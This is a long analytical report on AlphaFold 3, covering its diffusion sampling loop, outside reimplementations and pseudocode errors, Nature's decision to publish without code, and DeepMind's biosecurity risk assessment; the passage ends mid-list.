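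For each amino acid, nucleotide and ligand in the input, the program first looks up or generates a plausible shape for it on its own, and records each atom's element and charge. It then searches databases for related protein and RNA sequences and lines them up in a grid, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also searches for templates and converts each into a table of distances.

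The program uses these inputs to set up the table of token pairs, in which each entry holds 128 numbers. The kinase job described earlier has 332 tokens, so its table holds about 14 million numbers.

A short network of four blocks moves information from the related sequences into the pair table. For any two positions, it multiplies their features within each sequence and averages the products over all the sequences. The average reflects any tendency of the two positions to change together over evolution. After this stage the program stops using the related sequences, so any information from them that has not reached the pair table is lost.

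The pairformer then works on making the entries consistent with one another. If atom A is 3 ångströms from atom B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C can be at most 7 apart. To use this kind of constraint, the network updates the entry for each pair of tokens i and j with information about every third token k:

update to z(i,j) = g(i,j) × sum over all k of [a(i,k) × b(j,k)]

Here z is the pair table, a and b are transformed versions of it that the model learns in training, and g is a learned filter that controls how much of the update gets through. The design makes the rule easy to learn but does not force the distances to obey it. Because each calculation involves three tokens, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the input size.

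The diffusion module takes the finished features and random atom positions. EMBL-EBI compares the features to the text description that guides an image generator. The module works on local groups of atoms, then on whole tokens, then on atoms again, and outputs a new position for every atom.

A separate part of the network predicts how far off the structure is likely to be. Training it requires complete structures, but diffusion training covers only one noise-removal step at a time and so never produces them. Abramson and colleagues therefore generated complete structures during training with just 20 large steps, measured the errors in them, and trained this part to predict those errors.

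### The sampling loop

Algorithm 18 in the supplement, Sample Diffusion, turns random positions into a structure and is short enough to work through by hand. It follows a schedule of falling noise levels, where the noise level is the typical size, in ångströms, of the random error in each coordinate. Before every step, it recentres the whole complex and rotates it at random.

*RFDiffusion-3 / denoise.py*, part of a later protein-design program that borrows this sampler, breaks each round into adding noise, predicting and stepping. Written out in full, with x for an atom's current coordinate and c for the current noise level, a round goes like this:

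1. Raise the noise level a little: t = c × (1 + γ).
2. Add matching random noise to the coordinate: x_noisy = x + λ × √(t² − c²) × ε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. Have the network predict the clean coordinate, x_clean, from x_noisy.
4. Step towards the prediction: x_new = x_noisy + η × (c_next − t) × (x_noisy − x_clean) / t.

The settings γ, λ and η control how much noise to add and how far to step, and c_next is the next noise level on the schedule.

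Suppose one coordinate of an atom is at 20 ångströms, the noise level is 10 and the next level is 7.5. Let γ be 0.25 and let λ and η both be 1. These are round numbers chosen for the example, and AlphaFold 3's own settings differ. The noise level rises to 12.5, and the added noise has a standard deviation of √(12.5² − 10²) = 7.5. Say the random draw moves the atom by 5, to 25, and the network then predicts a clean position of 5. The new position is

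25 + (7.5 − 12.5) × (25 − 5) / 12.5 = 17.

The atom moves 40% of the way from 25 towards 5, and the next round starts at 17 with a noise level of 7.5.

The program moves only part of the way to 5 because predictions made from very noisy positions are rough, and stopping short leaves room for later rounds to correct them. The extra noise lets the program explore other arrangements. *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) gives a version of the loop in which the extra noise stops once the noise level falls below a threshold. From then on, the atoms only move towards the predictions.

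Blopig's *Analyzing AlphaFold 3’s Diffusion Trajectory* tracked a structure over the whole run. For most of the run, the chains and ligands move into position while atoms still overlap and bonds have impossible lengths. Around step 160 the noise level drops to about 1 ångström, and most of these local faults disappear soon afterwards.

A competent programmer could write this loop in an afternoon, but nearly all the difficulty is in the third step, where one line of pseudocode calls a large trained network.

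### What a working program also needs

One requirement for rebuilding the model is clean data. The Protein Data Bank is public, but its files are messy, and small choices about how to handle them affect both training and test scores. For the PoseBusters test alone, Abramson and colleagues removed chains that clashed with the ligand in six entries and cut down a seventh that was too large to run. They report these choices, and an outsider has to reproduce them and regenerate the AlphaFold-Multimer predictions that the team mixed into the training data. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that set out to rebuild the model in 2024, found that data was a bigger obstacle than computing power. In *Show HN*, a post by Ligo's founders on the forum Hacker News, EdHarris named processing the data, loading it efficiently and benchmarking properly as the main work still to do.

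The settings have to be right as well. If η were 1.5 in the example above, the atom would land at 13 instead of 17. The supplement lists many such values, but written descriptions contain slips that a program would not. One passage of the paper's methods gives 30 September 2021 as the training cut-off for the model used on PoseBusters, while other passages give 30 September 2019. Although not every slip is this easy to resolve, a careful reader can work out that 2019 is right, because the benchmark includes structures from 2021 and the team said it aimed to keep them out of training.

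Numerical details, such as how the program rounds, also affect the output. AlphaFold 3 runs the pairformer in a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Lorenzo Pazienza ran DeepMind's released code on different chips with the same weights, inputs and seeds. Switching between two generations of Google's AI chips changed which of the five structures ranked first in 18% of 300 predictions, though the structures themselves barely changed. The top structure switched between correct and incorrect in less than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. Rounding therefore rules out exact agreement even for people with the same code, weights, inputs and seeds, but it affects accuracy less than the seed does.

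Memory is a more practical problem. Ligo's *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation* reports that a straightforward version of the diffusion module frequently ran out of memory, because training uses 48 copies of it at once. Another operation, which the AlphaFold 3 paper describes as less demanding than its AlphaFold 2 equivalent, used four times as much memory when Ligo implemented it straightforwardly, so a volunteer had to write special code for it.

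Finally, the program needs weights. In the original training run, the model came close to its best accuracy within single chains after 20,000 steps, but took 60,000 to do so for contacts between proteins. Each step included 12,288 attempts at removing noise, so 60,000 steps included about 737 million. The usage example in *Implementation of Alphafold 3 in Pytorch*, a volunteer project, goes from one training step to a finished prediction with only the comment "after much training" in between.

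### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended pseudocode as an alternative that would "support reproducibility" when Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* asked about the paper. Whether she was right depends on what a reader wants to do:

- **Understand the method.** Pseudocode is very good for this, and often better than code, which buries the idea under details of memory and file formats. *The Illustrated AlphaFold* and the Blopig analysis both lean on the published algorithms.
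- **Rebuild the program.** Pseudocode gets an outsider most of the way. Where it is wrong or silent, the outsider has to guess, and a wrong guess may be hard to notice. Ligo warns that training often "fails silently", so that a model with a bug still learns but works slightly worse.
- **Obtain the same accuracy.** This takes the pseudocode plus data preparation, a lot of computing time and some luck with the guesses.
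- **Check the paper's own results.** Pseudocode is almost no help here, because the results came from one particular set of weights.

The published PoseBusters predictions were a partial exception to the last point, but the paper included no similar file for its DNA, RNA or antibody results.

If an outside team rebuilds the model from the paper's description and gets similar accuracy, the method can do what the paper claims, and DeepMind's numbers are much less likely to have been wrong. But if the rebuild does worse, the cause could be an exaggerated claim, an error in the pseudocode, a bug or too little training, and the team has no good way to tell which. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist who helped write the open letter to *Nature* about the missing code, said in the Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that it is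 "hard to evaluate a computational product without seeing the raw information".

### The reimplementations

At least six teams have published programs based on AlphaFold 3's design. The months in this table count from 8 May 2024:

| Program | Developer | Public by | Months | What the team claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu's PaddleHelix team | 30 August 2024 | Under 4 | Accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3 for common ligands, DNA, RNA and proteins |
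| Ligo's version | Ligo Biosciences | Early September 2024 | 4 | Single proteins only, with benchmarks to follow |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | 77% on PoseBusters, against AlphaFold 3's 76% |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 | Accuracy at AlphaFold 3's level |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | A "comprehensive" reproduction |
| OpenFold3-preview | AlQuraishi's group and the OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | 17 | A preview that aims at exact reproduction |

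Only the earlier reimplementations are a clean test of the pseudocode, because from 11 November 2024 anyone could also copy the model's structure from DeepMind's own inference code. HelixFold3, Ligo's version and Chai-1 came out before that date. Boltz-1 came out later that month, but its team would not have had time to read the code and then train a model from scratch.

These programs also differ in how closely they follow the original. Chai-1 adds features from a protein language model, a network trained on large numbers of protein sequences, so its score doesn't come only from following the supplement. OpenFold3 stays much closer. A comment in its source code (AlQuraishi Laboratory, 2026) identifies the main loop as an implementation of "AF3 Algorithm 1". According to Macinchem, the project aims for a "bitwise reproduction". Taken literally, that would mean output identical down to the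 last digit. A separately trained model cannot achieve this, and Pazienza found that AlphaFold 3 itself does not achieve it across different chips. The goal makes more sense for the code than for the predictions.

The accuracy claims come from the teams that built the models. By February 2026, however, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* had reported that models patterned on AlphaFold 3 nearly matched its performance. This is good evidence that the published description contained the essentials.

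### Errors in the pseudocode

Ligo gave the most detailed public account of what was wrong with the description. Its team listed three places where the pseudocode looked mistaken.

The clearest case concerns the network that moves information from related sequences into the pair table. In the published order, each of the four blocks updates the table and then refines the sequence features. The last block's refinement is therefore unused, since the program doesn't use the sequences again. Ligo swapped the two operations, which matches the order in part of AlphaFold 2. The team allowed that the four blocks might share one set of weights, in which case the final refinement would be harmless but pointless. The supplement calls the blocks "homogeneous", which could mean that they share weights or just that they have the same design.

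Another problem was in the formula that weights training errors by noise level. Diffusion models usually give less weight to errors at high noise levels, where nobody could predict the answer well. A standard formula, from a 2022 paper by Tero Karras and colleagues that AlphaFold 3's developers followed, is

weight = (t² + σ²) / (t × σ)²

where t is the noise level and σ is a constant for the typical spread of the data. This falls steadily as t rises. Ligo found that the weight in the supplement instead falls until t reaches 16 and then rises again. Putting a plus sign in place of the multiplication sign produces exactly this pattern, with the lowest point at t = σ, and Ligo also suspected a typing error that confused the two. At the start of training, the printed version made the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, two to three orders of magnitude too large.

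Ligo was least sure about the third item. Networks of this type normally have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. The pseudocode for the diffusion module does not include them. Ligo's models learned much faster with them, at least in short training runs, but the team could not tell whether DeepMind had omitted them from the model or only from the description.

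Readers could answer each of these questions in a few minutes if they had the code. The inference code that Google DeepMind released in November shows the order of operations and the connections between layers. Readers can't use it to determine the weighting formula, because running a trained model doesn't require one. The company still refers users of the code to the supplement for a detailed description of the method.

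Despite these problems, Ligo's model could produce a sample structure of a single protein after ten hours of training on eight A100 graphics processors. That training took 4,000 steps, a small fraction of the original run, and the result shows only that the program worked. Ligo had not yet trained the model on ligands, DNA or RNA.

### The forecast of "months of effort"

In May 2024, scientists who objected to the missing code argued in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), that turning the pseudocode into code that approximated the model's performance would take "months of effort." The group, which included Dunbrack, who had asked for the code as a reviewer, also doubted that outsiders could fully validate the result, given the restricted access to the original.

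They were right about the time. The fastest team took nearly four months. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group did not release a preview until October 2025, though GEN reported that it was already working from the pseudocode by June 2024. A team starting from the AlphaFold 3 supplement alone would have needed longer. AlphaFold 3 reuses many parts of AlphaFold 2, whose code was open, and Ligo took several core components from OpenFold, the retrainable version of AlphaFold 2.

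The letter was partly right about validation. A team could compare its model's predictions with AlphaFold 3's on the PoseBusters benchmark or, for proteins, DNA and RNA, through the server. But before November 2024 it could not compare the two models on a drug outside the benchmark, where a difference in quality would have mattered most to chemists.

The letter also called the effort a waste of "valuable time and resources". Several well-funded teams did solve the same problems at the same time, but they also produced things that DeepMind had not offered. Ligo and OpenFold released their code under a licence that allows commercial use, although HelixFold3's first release was for academic research only. Mathew, Kellogg and Lai packaged several models for university computing centres (*Protein structure prediction and design for high-throughput computing*, 2025). They could include the weights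 for Chai-1 and for Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, in the download, but users still had to register with Google for AlphaFold 3's. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a drug binds.

Having their own versions also let researchers change the model's internals. ByteDance later built a lighter version of Protenix, described in *Protenix-Mini* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The lighter model replaces AlphaFold 3's long sampling loop with one that takes only a few steps. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from another ByteDance project, cites both Boltz-1 and Protenix among the work it draws on.

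The benefits show that the supplement was a substantial disclosure, but they don't show that withholding the code was a good idea, since most of them could have come sooner if DeepMind had published it in May. By contrast, when Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger drug-discovery system, IsoDDE, in February 2026, its 27-page report offered little insight into how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American.

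## Nature's decision to publish without code

In May 2024, Nature required authors to share their code with readers but let editors make exceptions, and the editors made one for AlphaFold 3. They had a reasonable case for publishing a company's method with only pseudocode, but a much weaker one for putting the paper through peer review without giving the code to a reviewer who kept asking for it.

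### What the policy required

One passage of Nature's policy, quoted in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), required authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Nature's editorial of 22 May relied on a different passage, which the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* reproduced in a footnote. Under that passage, editors evaluate any reason for not sharing code and "reserve the right to decline the paper if important code is unavailable".

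The editors probably broke no rule by publishing without code, since a right to decline such a paper implies a right to accept it. But the quoted passage does not list which reasons count. The letter also objected that Nature would not generally tell readers the basis for these decisions.

Nature's journals had a separate rule about reviewing code. Scientifically Sound's *Preparing computer code for peer-review* (2019) describes an early 2018 editorial announcing that editors would ask reviewers, case by case, to examine code that was central to a paper's findings. Authors had to submit the source code or a compiled program, along with documentation and an installation guide.

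Code is central to the AlphaFold 3 paper because the main results measure how well a program performs. Reviewers can examine code in confidence, so a good reason to withhold it from the public is not necessarily a good reason to withhold it from them.

### Roland Dunbrack's review

Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase, repeatedly asked for the code while reviewing the paper but never received it. He told the editors that "publishing the paper without code would be a mistake", GEN reported. He then contacted Nature several times but did not see the revised paper before publication. James Fraser, a bioengineering professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and a co-author of the letter, wrote in *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals* (2024) that the journal had "ghosted" him.

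This account comes from Dunbrack and his colleagues, but part of it is consistent with a statement that Skipper, the editor-in-chief, gave to Retraction Watch. She said that when authors do not share code openly, Nature works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers receive. She did not address Dunbrack's requests.

Nature's editors published the revised paper without the code, knowing that at least one of the reviewers they had chosen, Dunbrack, had objected to its absence. Editors can overrule a reviewer, and they do not have to send every revision back to everyone who reviewed the first version.

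Alfonso Valencia, a director at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, wrote in Science Media Centre Spain's *Open or Closed Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that reviewers had no access to the system at all. The letter, which Valencia signed, claims only that Dunbrack did not get the code.

A reviewer who could run the full model would have had plenty to test. Structural biologists often have solved structures that they have not yet published, and these make a good test because the model cannot have seen them in training. The paper's own list of limitations suggests other checks:

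- **Handedness.** Many molecules have mirror-image forms, and two forms of the same drug can act very differently in the body. Abramson and colleagues found errors of this kind in 4.4% of their PoseBusters predictions, even after penalising them in the ranking. A reviewer could have checked whether the rate was higher for other kinds of compound.
- **Shape changes.** Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. A reviewer could have added and removed ligands from other proteins to see how often the model made the same mistake.

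Both checks need either the weights and the code or an account on DeepMind's server without the ligand restrictions. *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026) describes a service from Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, that lets reviewers run an author's program privately on the platform Code Ocean, with free computing time. Some Springer Nature journals were already offering it in late 2023. AlphaFold 3 may have been too demanding for the service, but DeepMind could have run the reviewers' test cases itself.

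### The open letter

Dunbrack, Fraser and eight colleagues submitted their open letter to Nature on 14 May, after posting it online. They wanted journals to enforce their written policies on giving code to reviewers and readers, no matter who wrote the paper. More than 500 people had signed by the time DeepMind promised an academic release. By 28 May, more than 1,050 had signed, including scientists at drug companies such as Moderna and Sanofi.

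### Nature's defence

Nature defended itself through Skipper's statement and the editorial. Neither was set out as a formal argument, but together they come to something like this:

1. Companies and other private funders pay for most of the world's research, and much of it never appears in a peer-reviewed journal.
2. Science is better off with a peer-reviewed paper that discloses part of a method than with no paper.
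3. Pseudocode and a free server give other scientists a way to reproduce and use the work.
4. Editors may also have to consider biosecurity when they decide whether authors must share code.

So, on this view, Nature was right to publish.

### Whether companies need an exception

The editors wrote that journals should "engage with the private sector" so that its scientists submit their work for peer review. They had reason to worry that companies would otherwise withhold their work, since no journal can make a company publish. Scientific American reported that Isomorphic kept its 2026 drug-discovery model to itself.

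Mohammed AlQuraishi told GEN that Nature seemed to apply a double standard, expecting source code from academics but excusing an industrial laboratory. He feared this would lower standards of openness across the field. Stephanie Wankowicz, the letter's lead author, called it a "two-tiered set of standards" and a very poor precedent.

The policy's exception was not limited to companies, so in principle a university group with a start-up to protect could ask for the same treatment. Showing a double standard in practice would require knowing how often academics ask and how often editors agree. Outsiders cannot know this if the journal does not explain its decisions.

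Fraser called it a "canard" that companies will not publish unless journals let them follow different rules. His reason was that many companies want Nature's stamp of approval. If he is right, the editors had bargaining power they did not use.

Only five days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. This gives him some support, because it suggests DeepMind was willing to share more than Nature had obtained. However, DeepMind might still have refused immediate release as a condition of publication. AlphaFold 2 is an imperfect precedent too, because DeepMind published it with open code before Alphabet launched Isomorphic.

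### Whether the alternative was no paper

DeepMind could also have described AlphaFold 3 publicly without a journal. Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science who had signed the letter, argued that it should have kept the paper on bioRxiv, a website for papers that have not been peer reviewed, until it released everything needed to reproduce the results. He thought a blog post would also have been enough, like the one OpenAI used to introduce its video model Sora. The letter likewise described the level of disclosure as right for an announcement on a company website. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist and computer scientist at Stanford, told Nature that what it had published was "in fact an advertisement and at best a white paper".

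A preprint could have contained the same pseudocode, letting other teams start rebuilding the model just as quickly. It would also have given readers a more accurate idea of how much outsiders had checked. In the editorial, Nature wrote that publishing peer-reviewed work from companies promotes "verification of the research". Johnson replied that it was unclear how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so.

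Peer review is still useful without code. Reviewers can ask whether a benchmark is suitable, whether the comparison with older software is fair, and whether the claims match the reported numbers, and they can request a fuller description. If the editors persuaded DeepMind to publish more of its algorithms than it otherwise would have, they helped outside developers. Skipper's remark about working with authors on alternatives makes such persuasion plausible, but it does not show what DeepMind would have published without Nature.

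Some readers were happy with Nature's decision. One commenter on Retraction Watch would rather companies published big advances in widely read journals, even with restrictions on code, than kept them secret.

The preprint argument is stronger than the claim that companies would publish anyway, because it holds even if DeepMind would never have agreed to share the code. If Nature had declined the paper, DeepMind could still have released the pseudocode in a preprint. It would have lost the journal's endorsement, which critics argued it had not earned.

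### Whether pseudocode and a server were enough

Since pseudocode is of little use for checking the paper's own results, this part of Nature's defence depended on the server.

The editors wrote that the "basics of how the community can use" AlphaFold "remain the same", since anyone with a Google account could use it free for non-commercial work. Fraser called this disingenuous, and the basics had changed, because scientists could run AlphaFold 2 on their own machines but not AlphaFold 3. The editors mentioned the daily limit and the restrictions on drug development. But Fraser pointed out that the server accepted only about 20 natural metabolites and ions, and wrote that scientists "cannot even reproduce the figures of the paper".

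The paper's gallery of six example complexes largely supports him. One, a part of the ribosome, exceeds the server's size limit. Three others contain specialised small molecules, including LGK974, that were not on the server's list. Users could probably have tried the other two, a protein with sugars attached and an antibody bound to a short piece of protein. The server therefore provided no support for the claim about drugs, which interested the critics most.

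### Biosecurity as a factor

Skipper told Retraction Watch that Nature considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" when it decides about data and code. She was describing the journal's general approach and did not say that biosecurity had determined this decision. Johnson could not find any statement by DeepMind that it had limited access because of biosecurity. Valencia found the justification unconvincing because other scientists would reproduce the model within months.

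Any risk from a public release would have been much smaller if only one reviewer had confidential access. For readers, Johnson argued that Nature should have demanded a partial release like the one DeepMind made in 2023 for AlphaMissense, a model for studying genetic diseases. DeepMind published that model's source code but withheld parts of the model for safety reasons.

### The addendum of November 2024

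In the editorial, Nature welcomed DeepMind's promise as "an important step" and said it would update the paper once the code was released. It did so on 27 November 2024, 16 days after the code's release and 203 days after the paper's original publication.

The update is an addendum of a few sentences. Abramson and colleagues say they had already provided pseudocode and free access to the server, then link to the inference code on GitHub. Journals generally use an addendum to add information and a correction to fix an error, so the format did not imply that anything was wrong with the original paper.

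The addendum does not mention the weights, any training code, or the separate copy of AlphaFold 3 that produced the PoseBusters results. Anyone would need that copy to repeat the test properly. However, academics with the standard weights could test the model on newer drug complexes of their choice, which is arguably a better check.

### Nature's code policy since then

Nature does not appear to have tightened its code rules in response to the dispute. In September 2024, Springer Nature's *Code policy* entitled reviewers to request code when they needed it for their evaluation, and listed the Nature journals among those that require authors to submit code for peer review. By August 2026 the publisher had renamed the page *Our Code Policy*, but the wording of these provisions was the same. Read literally, they would have entitled Dunbrack to what he asked for.

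The publisher also still accepts that authors cannot always release code publicly, and gives the example of code that would expose research participants' private data. Its guidance in *Supporting open science practices* also allows for legal and ethical concerns. In either case, authors must include a code availability statement. The original AlphaFold 3 paper had one, so this requirement would not have prevented its publication.

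Journals differ in how strictly they enforce code-sharing policies. Pastrana, a Springer Nature vice-president, reported in June 2026 that all 205 primary research articles published in Nature Computational Science since its launch in 2021 had public code. This shows that a strict approach can work, although a company determined to keep its code private would probably submit elsewhere. She also reported that only about 25% of reviewers said they had checked the code for the paper they were reviewing, so Dunbrack was unusual in pressing for the code.

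PLOS Biology, a non-profit journal, adopted more explicit rules for papers submitted from January 2026. Under PLOS's *Code availability*, editors may reject a paper if its code is essential but the authors cannot share it. If the journal learns of restrictions only after publication, it may issue a correction or an expression of concern, or retract the paper. Editors still make the decision, as they do at Nature, but authors can know in advance that withholding essential code could lead to rejection or retraction.

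## The biosecurity consultation and risk assessment

Google DeepMind published a seven-page biosecurity document on 8 May 2024, the day it launched AlphaFold 3. The company concluded that the model could be "safely released" and would not materially increase risk compared with structure-prediction tools already available. This was plausible for a restricted web server, but DeepMind published too little of its assessment for outsiders to check it, and did not say whether the conclusion also covered downloadable weights.

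### A broad definition of biosecurity

The document is *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues. Its eight authors include Pushmeet Kohli and John Jumper, who led DeepMind's protein structure team.

"Biosecurity" has traditionally meant protection against deliberate misuse of biology, such as bioterrorism. Griffin and colleagues define it as protection against any high-impact biological risk, whether it arises naturally, by accident, or because someone develops or uses a biological weapon. They acknowledge in a footnote that organisations define the term differently.

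Under this definition, a tool that helps scientists make a vaccine improves biosecurity. The paper notes that pandemics have caused most of the biological harm in history, including an estimated 27 million excess deaths from COVID-19, while deliberate development of bioweapons has been extremely rare since an international ban came into force in 1975. It then describes how scientists have used AlphaFold to study cholera, tuberculosis and malaria. A team at Oxford, for example, used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria protein that is a promising vaccine target, and showed where protective antibodies attach to it.

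The broad definition is reasonable, since a natural outbreak can kill as many people as an attack. But history is a better guide to natural outbreaks than to attacks, because a new tool could change what attackers can do. The rarity of past attacks is therefore only limited reassurance about a new model.

### Language models, design tools and AlphaFold

Griffin and colleagues discuss two kinds of AI that worry biosecurity specialists, and argue that AlphaFold differs from both:

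| Type of model | What the user gets | Concern described in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Answers in ordinary language | Someone could obtain information relevant to an attack |
| Biological design tool | A new protein or other molecule | Someone could engineer a more harmful pathogen or toxin |
| AlphaFold | The predicted shape of molecules the user has already specified | None specific to AlphaFold |

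They had not heard of any credible report of someone using, or trying to use, a design tool to cause harm. They said such work is technically complex and that attackers have simpler options without AI.

Predicting differs from designing, because AlphaFold 3 does not generate new molecules and its user must already have one in mind. However, prediction can help with design by letting people discard poor candidates before making them in a laboratory. An expert whom the Science Media Centre quoted at the launch welcomed this, saying that designers of new biological parts would spend less time testing designs that won't work.

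Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold has a "shared intellectual lineage" with design models and has supported progress in protein design. They do not discuss how much AlphaFold 3 itself might help someone who already has a design tool. They also do not describe, even in general terms, how a person might try to misuse a structure predictor.

### What DeepMind did

The document lists these measures:

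- DeepMind and outside partners researched how AI biology tools might develop, how people might use them, and what that would mean for biosecurity.
- The company's Responsible Development and Innovation team carried out an ethics and safety assessment with the AlphaFold team and outside experts. They considered the likelihood and impact of potential risks and benefits.
- DeepMind's own Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release.
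- DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts.
- Staff compared AlphaFold 3 with other AI biology tools and with the Protein Data Bank, which already contains structures from viruses and other pathogens.
- DeepMind trained, stored and ran the model on Google's infrastructure, with support from Google's security teams.
- The company monitored how people used AlphaFold and worked with EMBL-EBI on a free course. More than 10,000 people had used the course, almost a quarter of them in low- and middle-income countries.
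- DeepMind worked with governments and outside groups, including the UK's AI Safety Institute and a planned forum on AI and biology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

The assessment, the consultation and the comparison with existing resources are most relevant to whether AlphaFold 3 adds risk. Security protects the weights from theft, but it matters less once other institutions have copies. The course may increase the model's benefits without adding much information about its dangers.

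The review also had limited independence because the council belonged to DeepMind and had worked closely with the research teams since before AlphaFold's release in 2021, though its members probably understood the technology well.

### What "no material uplift" means

Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with "other readily available state-of-the-art structure prediction tools". Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a tool gives someone. As a formula:

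uplift = risk with AlphaFold 3 and existing tools − risk with existing tools alone

A tool can therefore provide no uplift and still be dangerous, if people could already do the same harm without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the choice of comparison affected research on language models. An early study gave students a language model and concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, later assigned 45 people to groups with either internet access alone or internet access and a language model. The groups with the model did not produce significantly better attack plans.

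For AlphaFold 3, the answer depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool:

| Compared with | What AlphaFold 3 adds |
|---|---|
| The roughly 200,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank | Predictions for a vast number of molecules and combinations that nobody has solved |
| AlphaFold 2 and its database of 200 million predictions | Ligands, DNA and RNA, and more accurate protein complexes |
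| The best prediction tools available in May 2024, DeepMind's choice | Higher accuracy for most types of interaction, in a single model |
| Open models available in 2026 | Much less, and possibly nothing for some tasks |

By 2026, other developers had caught up with AlphaFold 3. Biohub, a research organisation, reports that its open model ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to each other and to antibodies.

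DeepMind's baseline is sensible for deciding whether to release one more tool, but it is in tension with the company's other launch-day claim that AlphaFold 3 improved on existing methods by at least 50%. The two claims could both be true, because a large gain in accuracy adds little risk if the main obstacles to an attack lie elsewhere, such as in laboratory skill or access to materials. Peppin and colleagues make this argument about biological tools in general. Kahn noted at the launch that users would need a good understanding of biology and that someone would still have to make any molecule in a laboratory. Griffin and colleagues mention the expertise that narrow biology models require, but do not explain why AlphaFold 3's extra accuracy in particular would make no material difference.

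The document also measures benefits and risks against different baselines. The cholera, tuberculosis and malaria work relied on earlier versions of AlphaFold, so it shows the benefits of having AlphaFold compared with not having it. But the document measures risk relative to AlphaFold 2. A consistent comparison would measure how much AlphaFold 3 adds to both the benefits and the risks. The document does include some benefits that AlphaFold 3 adds, such as accurately reproducing the structure of an enzyme and RNA from the parasite that causes East African sleeping sickness.

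Comparing each model only with its immediate rivals can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose five releases in a row each raise some risk by 10% over the previous one, and a developer considers 10% immaterial. Every release would pass, but the risk would have risen by 61% in total. These numbers are invented, and AlphaFold 3 may have added far less than 10%. A developer could catch this by also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date in the past.

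### A server or downloadable weights

When DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024, it provided access only through a server, which it could restrict further or close if something went wrong. It would have no such control over downloaded weights. Developers cannot recall a tool after an open-source release, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026).

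It is unclear which release DeepMind assessed. If the company meant that the model itself added no material risk, the conclusion would cover the weights too. If it meant that the server added none because of its restrictions, releasing the weights would need a new assessment. The comparison with other "readily available" tools, some of which people could download, fits the first reading. But the document introduces AlphaFold 3 as something scientists can access through the server, which fits the second. Griffin and colleagues do not mention the weights, let alone give biosecurity as a reason to withhold them.

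The distinction became important in November 2024, when DeepMind began giving the weights to approved academics. By 3 December the US National Institutes of Health had made AlphaFold 3 available to all users of its computing cluster, according to NIH's *alphafold2 on Biowulf*. DeepMind's application process let it choose who received the weights but gave it little control over individual predictions.

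In a note added to the launch announcement, Google DeepMind said only that it had released the code and weights to help advance research. It does not appear to have published a separate biosecurity assessment for that release. Any added biosecurity risk was probably smaller than it would have been in May, because HelixFold3 and Chai-1 were already available.

### Jumper's version of the conclusion

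Jumper gave reporters a different version. According to Kahn, he said AlphaFold 3's potential benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk it might present for bioweapons. GEN later repeated this account.

Jumper's test is different from DeepMind's written one. A tool that saved 1,000 lives a year but also caused an expected ten extra deaths would pass Jumper's test, because its benefits far outweigh its risks. It might still fail the written test, because ten extra deaths could be a material uplift. A useless tool might have no uplift and no benefits, in which case it would pass the written test but fail Jumper's.

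The two statements are compatible if the marginal risk is very small. Jumper co-wrote the document, and Kahn paraphrased him, so the difference may come partly from the reporting. Still, people who read only the news coverage would have learned that DeepMind accepted some added risk in return for large benefits, whereas the document described that risk as immaterial. The document's claim about risk is stronger and needs more evidence about what the model can do.

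### The 50 experts

DeepMind's figure of more than 50 experts appeared in three places, with different descriptions:

| Source | Expertise | What the consultation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues | Fields ranging from DNA synthesis and virology to national security | The "AlphaFold development life cycle" |
| Google DeepMind's launch announcement | Biosecurity, research and industry, with specialist third parties in addition | "Successive AlphaFold models" |
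| Kahn's report of Jumper's remarks | Biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety | No period given |

The descriptions of expertise could all fit the same group, but the period of the consultation matters more. DeepMind began looking at biosecurity in 2020, so the total may include people who gave their views on AlphaFold 2, years before AlphaFold 3 was ready. The company has not said how many discussed AlphaFold 3 or saw what it could do. Kahn links the figure directly to the conclusion about AlphaFold 3, which could give the impression that all of them did.

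The launch announcement says DeepMind had "now engaged with" more than 50 experts, building on its consultations for AlphaFold 2. This could mean that the 50 were in addition to those consulted for AlphaFold 2, but the document's reference to the whole development life cycle makes a running total more likely.

Griffin and colleagues say they wanted the experts' views on benefits and risks, but they do not claim that the experts endorsed the release. DeepMind could have published the same figure of 50 experts consulted if 45 had supported the release and five had strongly objected.

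### What DeepMind left out

Apart from the number of experts, the document contains almost no information about the consultation. It does not include:

- the experts' names or employers, or whether DeepMind paid them
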